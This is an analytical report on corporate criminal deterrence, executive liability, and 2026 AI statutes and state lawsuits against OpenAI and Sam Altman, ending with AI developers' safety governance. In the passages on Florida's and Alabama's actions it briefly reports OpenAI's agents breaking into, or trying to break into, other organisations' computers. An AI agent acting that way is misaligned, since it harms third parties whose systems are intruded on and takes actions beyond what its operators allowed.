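Public Citizen found that 15% of the Justice Department's agreements with large companies involved repeat offenders, according to Claypool. Garrett names seven financial companies that prosecutors pursued repeatedly within a few years: AIG, Barclays, Credit Suisse, HSBC, JPMorgan, Lloyds and UBS. He complained that official guidelines did not cover how to treat repeat offenders, and that such companies still obtained leniency. The Biden administration later told prosecutors to "disfavor" successive agreements with the same company, but Boeing received its second agreement in 2025.

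Repetition appears less common in the official sentencing figures. In fiscal 2025, courts applied the guidelines for calculating fines to 36 organisations and added points for previous misconduct in only two cases, or 6%. This figure and the earlier percentage measure different things, because the guidelines count only similar misconduct within the past ten years and most of the organisations sentenced are small.

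A loose definition of "repeat offender" would include Volkswagen, Purdue and Boeing, but a strict one could exclude all three. Volkswagen's 1974 settlement over emissions switches was civil, so it left no criminal record. Purdue's second set of crimes differed from its first. Boeing has had two agreements, but both concern the same charge, and prosecutors never brought a new one over the door plug.

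Size also inflates the figures for large companies. If each division of a company has a 1% chance per decade of committing an offence that leads to a federal case, a company with 100 divisions has a 63% chance of facing at least one such case in a decade, even if its staff are no less honest than those of a company with one division.

Public Citizen (2019) concluded that it was "past time to do away with deferred and nonprosecution agreements". The 15% figure can't support that on its own, because it excludes undetected offences and there is no matching rate for similar companies that had to plead guilty. Garrett's list of banks better supports a narrower complaint, that a company can offend several times and remain eligible for leniency.

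### Does punishing companies deter them?

In a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy, Simpson and colleagues combined studies that measured the effect of laws, punishments and regulation on corporate offending. Of the 25 average effects they calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

The table gives their main results for offending by companies. A positive number means less offending. Correlations run from −1 to 1 and group differences are in standard deviations, so the two are not on the same scale. Every row except the third comes from studies that compared companies at one point in time.

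| What the studies examined | Measure | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punishment | Group difference | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Punishment, with companies followed over time | Correlation | 2 | −0.053 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Regulation, such as inspections | Group difference | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
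| Regulation, such as inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures together | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |
| Laws | Group difference | 5 | 0.021 | −0.00 to 0.04 |

The eight comparisons under regulation are the best evidence that outside pressure improves conduct, and they show a large difference between groups of companies. The 18 correlations, however, show a slight association between more regulation and worse conduct. Simpson and colleagues speculate that too much regulation may provoke defiance. A simpler possibility is that regulators more often inspect companies they already suspect, which would make inspections look harmful even if they helped.

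Combining several kinds of measure had a more consistent effect. Five of the six results for companies were positive, and four of those were statistically significant. But the effect was small, with a correlation of 0.114, which means that differences in these measures account for just over 1% of the variation in offending.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later version of the analysis, covered 80 effects from 58 studies. It again found that regulation was the only single approach with a significant effect on companies, and that the results were inconsistent. It favoured a mix of measures, which it compared to the criminologist John Braithwaite's "responsive regulation", in which regulators begin with persuasion and turn to punishment if a company resists. Braithwaite's reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), welcomed the review and the number of useful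 studies it had found, but agreed that those studies had limits for most of the review's tests.

Those limits are serious. Most of the averages rest on fewer than ten studies, and few studies could establish that the penalty came before the change in conduct. Where Simpson and colleagues could compare study designs, experiments found weaker deterrence than other studies did, and older studies nearly always found stronger deterrence than newer ones. The offences ranged from late paperwork to fatal safety violations. The search for studies ended in summer 2012, before BP's Deepwater Horizon plea and before any of the Volkswagen or Boeing penalties.

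*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, on the Justice Department's research website CrimeSolutions, rates these strategies "Ineffective" on the basis of the Campbell review, a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. For regulation, it cites the 18 correlations but omits the eight comparisons that found a large benefit. For punishment, it treats the lack of a statistically significant effect as evidence of no effect. The ten correlations it relies on are compatible with anything from a slight increase in offending to a modest but useful reduction.

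## Do people decide differently when they are punished personally?

The evidence that personal punishment changes decisions is encouraging but limited. In some surveys, managers who expect arrest, lawsuits or dismissal are less willing to break the law. Experiments with real money compare penalties on one person with penalties on a group, but their results conflict. Legal changes have made more executives personally answerable, but the effects of those changes are hard to isolate.

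### What managers say they would do

Researchers can rarely watch managers decide whether to break the law, so they ask them what they would do in hypothetical situations. *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 161 people, most of whom routinely dealt with environmental decisions at work. In one scenario a manager ignores a regulator's order, and in another a manager knowingly releases a toxic substance into a waterway. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to do the same. About 70% of the 237 answers were zero, but 61 of the 161 people admitted some chance of offending.

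Respondents also estimated how likely the manager was to be arrested or personally sued, and how serious that would be for them. A one-unit rise on this scale was associated with 43% lower odds of being willing to offend. A similar scale covered losing a job, having worse job prospects and losing the respect of business associates if the company found out but the authorities did not. A one-unit rise on that scale was associated with 51% lower odds.

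The survey asked about penalties on the company too. People who expected heavy penalties for themselves also expected them for the company, so the analysis couldn't separate the two effects. When Simpson and colleagues tested each type of penalty separately, personal penalties had the stronger and more consistent association with willingness to offend. This result, which appears only in a footnote, is direct but weak support for personal penalties.

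The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random. Someone who finds pollution repugnant may also assume that courts punish it severely, so her conscience could explain both answers. The researchers did randomly vary some details of the scenarios, including whether the company had fired or reprimanded managers for similar conduct. The odds of offending were 39% lower when the company had fired managers and 48% lower when it had reprimanded them, but neither effect was statistically significant in this small sample.

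The respondents may also be unusual. Three of the 48 manufacturers the researchers approached agreed to take part, and one of those withdrew. The other respondents came from a mailing list, where about 12% of those contacted responded. The threat of arrest or a lawsuit mattered among the manufacturers' staff, while the threat of losing jobs and respect mattered among the mailing-list respondents.

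The threat of damage to jobs and reputation deterred people less when they thought the offence might help their career. Among people who saw no career benefit, the predicted chance of being willing to offend fell from 31% to 6% as the expected damage went from low to high. Among those who rated the chance of a career benefit at 5 out of 10, it fell only from 47% to 30%. The difference between the groups was of borderline significance, but it suggests that the effect of a personal penalty depends partly on what the company rewards.

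Other surveys offer less evidence that legal penalties deter managers. *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (Smith, Simpson and Huang, 2007) found that the threat of legal action had no direct effect on American managers' willingness to commit an offence. The threat seemed to work indirectly, by affecting how wrong managers thought the act was and what else they expected to suffer for it. Managers were more willing to commit the offence when a supervisor ordered it.

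Smith and colleagues also review earlier research, including a 1996 study in which Paternoster and Simpson found that threats of punishment mattered mainly to people with weak moral objections to the offence. This fits the large share of zeros in the later survey. Most managers may not need the threat, but it may still work on the few who do. In research on tax compliance, Klepper and Nagin found that fear of prosecution can appear to have no effect in a simple test but a strong effect once the analysis allows for a threshold. If the same is true of managers, slightly raising a negligible risk of prosecution would achieve little.

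### When colleagues pay too

In laboratory experiments, people make choices for small amounts of real money instead of saying what they would do. In *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations*, Huo and Sooy put 369 students at a Canadian university into groups of three: a manager, a coworker and an investor. The rules required the manager to pass the firm's whole profit to the investor. A manager who kept all of it gained C$3.75 but faced a 50% chance of an audit and a fine. A manager who passed on 80% broke the spirit of the rule but could not be fined.

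In half of the experiment, only the manager risked a fine. In the other half, the coworker, who had no say in the cheating and gained nothing from it, would also pay the same fine.

| What the manager did | Only the manager risked a fine | The coworker risked one too |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the whole profit | 24% | 9% |
| Passed on 80%, enough to avoid any fine | 47% | 71% |
| Passed on nothing | 29% | 20% |

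The drop in the last row could easily be chance. The clearer effect was that managers did the bare minimum more often when a colleague was also at risk. Huo and Sooy suggest that these managers could tell themselves they were protecting the colleague, and so thought less about the investor. Students in the other two roles expected the opposite. If employees behave the same way, a fine on the whole company might encourage them to keep it out of trouble without serving the rule's purpose.

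A larger experiment points the other way. In *The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Tønnesen and colleagues, 2026), 702 people in the UK played five rounds of an online game in which they could under-report their income for tax. A 30% chance of an audit raised compliance by 14.2 percentage points. Punishing the whole group of three raised it by 5.6 points more than punishing only the cheat, perhaps because people didn't want to hurt others. Unlike colleagues in a company, who may agree on a story, the players could not talk to each other, according to Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group—not just the individual*.

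Group penalties may be most useful when nobody can tell who cheated. Schild's *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* reports four experiments in which participants could lie for money. Nobody could prove that a particular person had lied, but the group's total showed roughly how many had. The threat of punishing everyone cut dishonesty by about 40%, similar to the effect of individual penalties in other research. But *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski and Han, 2021) found that penalizing a whole group when one member failed to contribute to a common fund was ineffective overall, and most participants thought it unfair.

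In all these group penalties, the person who cheated paid along with everyone else, so the results show what happens when colleagues suffer too. A fine on a large company, by contrast, may cost the decision-maker almost nothing. HWR Berlin, a university, describes a tax experiment that comes closer to that situation. Teams were almost as honest as individuals when one member bore the full economic consequences of a decision, but less honest when the members shared the gains and losses. Since both the gains and the losses changed, we can't tell from the result which of them mattered.

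A single game can settle little about punishment, because the effect varies with the game's design. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Rand, 2026) reports on 7,100 people playing 360 versions of a game about contributing to a common fund. Allowing punishment improved the players' welfare by as much as 43% or reduced it by as much as 44%, depending on the version.

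There is also a theoretical reason to doubt how well penalties harsh enough to destroy a firm deter the people in it. Hamdani and Klement (2008), in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, point out that a firm can be destroyed only once, so the threat weakens if a partner expects her colleagues to destroy it anyway. One such penalty fell on the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction in 2002 for destroying documents about its client Enron. In the United States, 28,000 people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

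Suppose a partner has $1 million invested in such a firm, and an offence by her would create a 10% risk of destroying it. If everyone else is honest, the offence costs her $100,000 on average. If her colleagues' offences already create a 60% risk of collapse, hers raises the total only to 64%, which costs her $40,000 on average. An offence worth $60,000 to her is now attractive. Her colleagues' offences would not weaken the deterrent effect of a fine that she alone had to pay.

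### Signatures, named managers and returned bonuses

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a company publicly traded in the United States to certify its quarterly and annual reports. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and doing so wilfully carries up to 20 years and $5 million.

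The signature makes it harder for an executive to say that the accounts were someone else's job, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who had run the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's accounting fraud.

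Sarbanes-Oxley is a poor natural experiment because its certification rules applied to nearly all public companies at about the same time, leaving few similar companies for comparison. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their financial controls. Any improvement in the accounts after 2002 could be due to those changes or to the shock of the scandals. And an executive who is now afraid to sign false accounts can still meet a profit target by postponing maintenance.

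Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016, is meant to establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators do not have to prove that the manager intended the breach or knew of it.

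Penalties under the regime have been few and fairly small. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts in 2018. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million. Abarca's case is a useful precedent because regulators held an individual responsible for a technical project on which many people worked, but it isn't evidence that other managers became more careful.

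The regime allows a better comparison than Sarbanes-Oxley because it covered banks before it reached most other British financial firms in December 2019. Researchers could compare the two groups over the period when only banks were covered, although banks were also adapting to other reforms after the financial crisis.

Clawback rules let or require a company to recover pay it has already awarded. Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, companies listed on American stock exchanges must recover bonuses that executives received because of mistaken accounts. The rule covers the previous three years and applies even if the executive did nothing wrong, so nobody has to prove intent. It also bars the company from indemnifying executives against the loss. But it applies only when a company corrects its accounts, so an unsafe aircraft or a badly cemented well would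 not trigger it. Many companies had adopted clawbacks voluntarily before the rule, and the boards that chose to do so may already have been stricter than others.

### What the Justice Department has said and done

The US Justice Department has repeatedly promised to focus on individuals, under administrations of both parties.

| Date | Policy |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | A memorandum by Sally Yates denies companies any credit for cooperation unless they hand over all relevant facts about the individuals involved |
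| November 2018 | Companies need to identify only the people substantially involved |
| October 2021 | The department restores the broader requirement |
| March 2023 | A three-year pilot lets companies subtract pay they recover from wrongdoers from their own fines |
| May 2025 | A new memorandum makes prosecuting individual criminals the "first priority" |

In December 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told defence lawyers that holding individuals accountable was the "strongest deterrent" to corporate wrongdoing, and that it did far more than a huge fine paid only years into the case, according to Holland & Knight's *DOJ Leaders Affirm New Approach To Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (2025).

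The surveys give this claim some support, but they don't show that one deterrent is much stronger than the other. Blanche's point about delay also applies to individuals. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, but no German court sent any of its managers to prison until 2025.

The department's record is less consistent than its statements. Hinton and Huffman found that the Fraud Section's cases against individuals linked to corporate fraud and bribery have fallen markedly since 2019. In May 2025, the month of the new memorandum, the department agreed not to prosecute Boeing and charged no one else over the 737 MAX.

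The sums in the pay pilot have also been modest. The chemical company Albemarle withheld $763,453 in bonuses from employees suspected of wrongdoing in a bribery case it settled in 2023. The software company SAP withheld $109,141 in a similar case settled in 2024. Each sum was deducted from the company's fine and was less than 1% of it. Both companies held back bonuses they had not yet paid, which is much easier than recovering money people have already spent.

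Blanche also said that prosecutors should seek a criminal resolution with a company only when they can identify at least one culpable individual. This would stop companies from paying to settle a case while the people responsible stay anonymous. But it might also spare a company that is too disorganised for anyone to work out who was at fault, as with the Boeing door plug. Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties on the company matter most in such cases, and Schild's experiments suggest that they can work there. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) use psychological research in *Battle for our Souls* to argue for holding both companies and individuals liable.

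### Objections to punishing individuals

Critics of personal liability worry that the blame will fall on junior staff. An IESE Business School article cites research by its author and George Serafeim, which found that senior male executives who commit white-collar crimes tend to be punished more lightly. This is more troubling because Smith and colleagues found in their surveys that managers are more willing to offend when a supervisor orders it. Punishing only the subordinate would leave the supervisor free to give the same order to someone else.

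The best way to keep senior people from passing blame down is to assign them responsibility in advance, as the British regime does. A chief information officer who is already named as responsible for a project cannot easily blame a programmer. Requiring companies to report on everyone involved helps less if senior managers control the investigation.

People who fear punishment may also hide problems or stop writing things down. Volkswagen employees destroyed documents as regulators closed in, but personal fear may not have been their only reason, because the company also faced enormous penalties. The law can encourage honest managers to keep records by letting them escape punishment if they show that they took reasonable steps. Records of the warnings they received and how they responded then protect them. This defense won't help someone who has already ignored a warning. Leniency for an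 early confession is a better incentive for that person, and American antitrust prosecutors offer it to individuals who report a cartel.

It is harder to test whether good candidates would turn down jobs that carry personal liability. None of the experiments described here let people refuse the manager's role, and a bank that fills a vacancy can't know who would have applied without the liability. Good candidates are most likely to be put off if a manager can lose everything over an honest mistake or something a colleague hid. A cap on the penalty, or a defence for people who took reasonable care, addresses much of this concern. Some refusals might even be useful, because a candidate who won't take responsibility for a system when nobody can explain its risks to her alerts the board to that problem.

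Companies may raise pay to make up for the risk, but this does not cancel the deterrent. The employee in Polinsky and Shavell's example takes care even though her wage has risen to cover the risk of a fine. A more serious problem is that if the penalty applies only to bonuses, the company can move pay from bonuses into salary, which leaves less to claw back.

The hardest objection is that prosecutors often cannot prove intent when many people each know part of the story. Scrushy's acquittal shows that even a signature and a series of cooperating witnesses may not be enough. One answer is to use lighter penalties that don't depend on intent, such as the British fines, the American clawback rule or the responsible corporate officer doctrine used against Purdue's executives. Coffee proposes a non-criminal penalty that would cut the incentive pay of a convicted company's senior managers as a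 group. Some of them would be innocent, but so are most of the shareholders who pay now, and the managers are much better placed to prevent the next offence.

Such penalties may deter people even if they are mild, as long as they are likely. Research by Mark Cohen, which Simpson and colleagues cite, found that Coast Guard inspections reduced oil spills, and that how often inspections took place mattered more than how severe the penalties were. Those results concern companies, not individual managers, but a modest pay cut that nearly always follows a serious failure might change more decisions than a prison sentence that almost nobody receives.

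## Whom can today's AI laws and lawsuits reach?

The main European Union, California and New York laws on advanced AI models penalize developers but not their executives. Executives face more personal risk under older consumer protection, negligence and securities laws. Florida and Texas are suing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, under consumer protection law, but neither state has yet won a ruling that he is liable.

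### What the AI statutes penalize

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

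California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed it with maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but later amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

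| Law | Who pays | Maximum penalty | What triggers it | Penalty on an officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the Act's rules for these models, misleading the Commission, refusing it access to a model, or ignoring its demand for corrective measures | None |
| California SB 53 | Developer with revenue above $500 million a year | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or report what the law requires, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own published plan | None |
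| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Failing to make required reports, or making false statements | None |

A catastrophe does not by itself violate SB 53. A developer that published an honest plan, followed it and promptly reported the disaster would owe no penalty under that law, however many people died, although victims could still sue under ordinary law. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is also tiny for the largest developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, and $1 million is less than a thousandth of 1% of that. The EU's limit is much higher, and a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

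The EU Act's definition of a provider includes individuals who release a model under their own name, but not executives whose employer releases one. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise to allocate responsibility for the most serious risks at every level of the company. Britain's Senior Managers Regime also requires firms to allocate responsibility, but it lets regulators fine the responsible manager, which the Commission can't do. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed required a developer to designate senior staff to ensure compliance, but only the developer would have paid any penalty.

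### Florida's case against Altman

A chief executive is not normally liable for the company's debts, but he can be liable for wrongs in which he personally took part, even if he was acting for the company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against five OpenAI entities and Altman, is written to fit this rule. It alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features went into production. It also alleges that he released GPT-4o without sufficient safety review, although OpenAI's scientists had urged caution.

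Florida makes these claims about decisions inside OpenAI "upon information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. It will need documents or witnesses to prove them. If it gets that evidence, the case could establish which executive approved a product over which objection, something prosecutors never established at Boeing.

Nine of the ten counts name Altman. They cover unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. The tenth, fraudulent misrepresentation, names only the OpenAI companies. Most of the claims against Altman therefore do not require Florida to prove that he meant to deceive anyone. Difficulty proving intent defeats many criminal cases against executives. Even the civil penalty for "willful" violations, up to $10,000 each, applies if a defendant should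 have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The defective design claim is probably the hardest to sustain against Altman personally, because that kind of liability normally falls on the business that makes or sells a product.

The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, but the court could count far fewer violations.

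Even if Altman lost, he might not pay the penalties and damages himself. The OpenAI entities are Delaware companies, so they could pay them for him if he had acted in good faith, and a finding that he should have known better would not rule that out. Florida's requested remedies do not include an order forbidding OpenAI to reimburse him.

OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court, where Judge Aileen Cannon took it over, as reported in WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). By 10 September, a federal judge had sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

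On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. The state cites several incidents in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into, or tried to break into, other organisations' computers. It also argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such limits and asked the government to impose them.

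OpenAI has given a fuller defence in a private suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The alleged gunman used ChatGPT, but OpenAI argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would apply to only part of Florida's case, which also concerns how OpenAI advertised ChatGPT and collected children's data.

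### Texas and the other states

Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Collin County on 23 October 2026. *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports two counts, one under the state's deceptive trade practices law and one under a law protecting children online. Texas is trying to hold Altman personally liable for the alleged deception, which *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) calls "an unusual move". The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, a ban on minors using ChatGPT, and a requirement that a court-appointed expert approve new models.

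OpenAI replied that it continually improves ChatGPT with experts' help and would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". In the statement Smalley quotes, OpenAI did not address Altman's own liability.

The two cases are not fully independent. The lawyer Ashley Keller represents both states, and the two filings share whole phrases. Politics may also have influenced the Texas suit. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Ken Paxton, the attorney general who filed the suit, was then running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. The allegations may still be true, but these facts are a reason not to treat the second suit as confirmation of the first.

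Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these suits also centre on false claims of safety and that Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen other cases in California, and at least one of the earlier ones names Altman.

A government can name an executive in a headline without putting him at any legal risk. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced an inquiry into a hack by OpenAI's agents. But the order to produce documents, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), is addressed to an OpenAI company, for the attention of its chief lawyer.

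### A suit that names only companies

In November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies are building systems they can't control and have no realistic plan to prevent the harm. It quotes warnings about AI from Altman, Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, but names none of them as defendants.

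The nonprofits ask for an injunction and no money. Under the California law they use, private plaintiffs can't collect damages, and only government lawyers can seek civil penalties. If the nonprofits win, the companies could lose a great deal of business without paying a fine.

An injunction can still reach individuals. A court order against a company generally binds its officers once they know of it, and a judge can fine or jail those who deliberately disobey. If a court barred a company from training a certain kind of model, an executive who ordered the training anyway would be in contempt of court. That threat is more immediate than a share of a later fine, and a court could decide whether the executive disobeyed the order much more easily than it could decide who was to blame for an accident. But the plaintiffs have to win the order first, and a judge may hesitate to supervise AI research.

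### Proposals that pull in opposite directions

A bill in Illinois, SB 3444, would protect developers of the most advanced AI models from liability if a model helped to kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. A developer would lose this protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or if it had not published a safety plan. According to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, the bill contains no way to enforce the plan.

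OpenAI backed SB 3444, saying it reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require published safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children. The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that fault usually doesn't matter when a company does something highly dangerous, and that intent involving AI would be very hard to prove. Experts thought in April 2026 that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

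The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants nearly the reverse. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* sets out a model bill for the institute that any state could adopt. It would require developers to pay compensation for catastrophic harm whether or not they had been careless. The thresholds include 100 deaths and $1 billion in property damage, close to those in the Illinois bill.

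Suppose a developer carelessly, but not recklessly, skips a safety test, and its model then causes an accident that kills 150 people. Under SB 3444, the developer would owe the victims nothing if it had published a safety plan. Under the model bill, it would owe them full compensation whether or not it had run the test.

The model bill might also make executives liable. Its definition of a developer includes any person who controls the company "through day-to-day managerial authority" over how it develops, trains, evaluates or releases models. Individuals who have this authority seem to be covered, because the definition exempts individual board members who lack it, though the clause could be meant only for parent companies. Each developer in the chain is liable for the whole loss, so victims could claim all of it from a chief executive who counts as a developer. The bill has no cap on liability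 and no defence for people who took reasonable care, so it could deter good candidates from taking the job.

Another clause voids any contract that requires someone other than a developer to cover a developer's liability. It is meant to stop AI companies from passing the cost to customers who build products on their models. The clause would not prevent an AI company from covering its own chief executive, because the company is itself a developer. Read literally, however, it would void liability insurance, because an insurer is not a developer and its policy is a contract to cover the loss. Tsalidis probably didn't intend that, since the only contracts criticized in the bill's findings are those with other businesses in the supply chain. A state that adopted the bill would need to clarify whether insurance is allowed, since victims may depend on it to be paid.

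The model bill is still a template, with a blank where the name of the state would go.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a third approach on 8 September 2026. It would let prosecutors bring criminal charges against a company whose AI system took part in a crime, and let courts impose fines, restitution and monitoring. Uthmeier said the corporation that designed a chatbot can be charged, although the chatbot itself cannot. His office did not release the full text or specify what the company must have known or intended, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The proposal needs the legislature's approval.

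He didn't mention the people who designed it. The proposal as announced includes the penalties that BP, Volkswagen and Purdue faced, and nothing that would reach an executive. Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation connected to the Florida State University shooting. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that the state has expanded its probe of OpenAI to consider possible criminal charges.

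### What AI companies disclose about protecting their leaders

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe any law, charter provision, contract or insurance that protects its directors and officers from liability. Anthropic took on this duty when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It is a Delaware corporation, so it can offer its directors and officers the same indemnification and insurance as Boeing or AmerisourceBergen.

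Anthropic and OpenAI Group, OpenAI's main business, are also public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, however, the directors owe the public no duty that it can enforce. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares (or $2 million worth in a listed company, if that is less) can sue over the balance. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith, so the company can still cover the director's costs.

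Directors are more exposed over what they tell investors. Once an S-1 takes effect, everyone who signed it and every director can be personally liable to investors if it contains a material falsehood. Directors and officers can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The Securities and Exchange Commission considers a company's promise to cover this liability unenforceable, although insurance commonly pays. Someone who signs a false statement about safety could therefore owe money to shareholders who lost money because of it, while SB 53 would penalize only the company for a similar statement to the public. At Boeing, too, the only penalty on an executive concerned a statement to investors.

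Anthropic has also warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning concerns harm to customers and the public, not lawsuits against directors. But if insurers also excluded AI risks from directors' policies because they could not price them, Anthropic's leaders would depend on the company's own promise to pay, which would be worth little if the same disaster had bankrupted it.

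People close to an executive might also decide whether to cover him. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of shares. Directors who are parties to the case can't take part in the decision about coverage, but founders with that much power would probably influence who else sits on the board.

Frank warnings about a product's risks can protect a company's leaders from claims that they misled investors, but can also be used as evidence that they knew the product was dangerous. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who read that would struggle to claim later that the company had hidden the danger. But in its case against OpenAI, Florida uses similar warnings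 to argue that Altman knew ChatGPT could cause harm and released it anyway.

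## Which lessons carry over to AI developers?

A large penalty on an AI company would probably cost its ordinary managers as little as BP's and Boeing's penalties cost theirs. But some founders own enough of their companies to lose millions of dollars from a single fine. How much that matters depends on who makes the safety decisions.

### Who decides how much safety is enough

Someone at each AI developer has to decide how long to test a model, how much to spend on safeguards and when to release it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* give most of the power over these decisions to a few senior people.

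| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report every three to six months | Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal leaders |
| Decide whether to go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "OpenAI Leadership" |
| Oversee the decision | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

Anthropic's board and trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. But the board and trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway. The Responsible Scaling Officer also monitors whether safety work gets enough resources. At OpenAI, the board committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, according to a progress report (OpenAI, 2025).

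The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose a majority of its directors. But Mowshowitz reads the company's share filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well it behaves as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026)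 reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety work.

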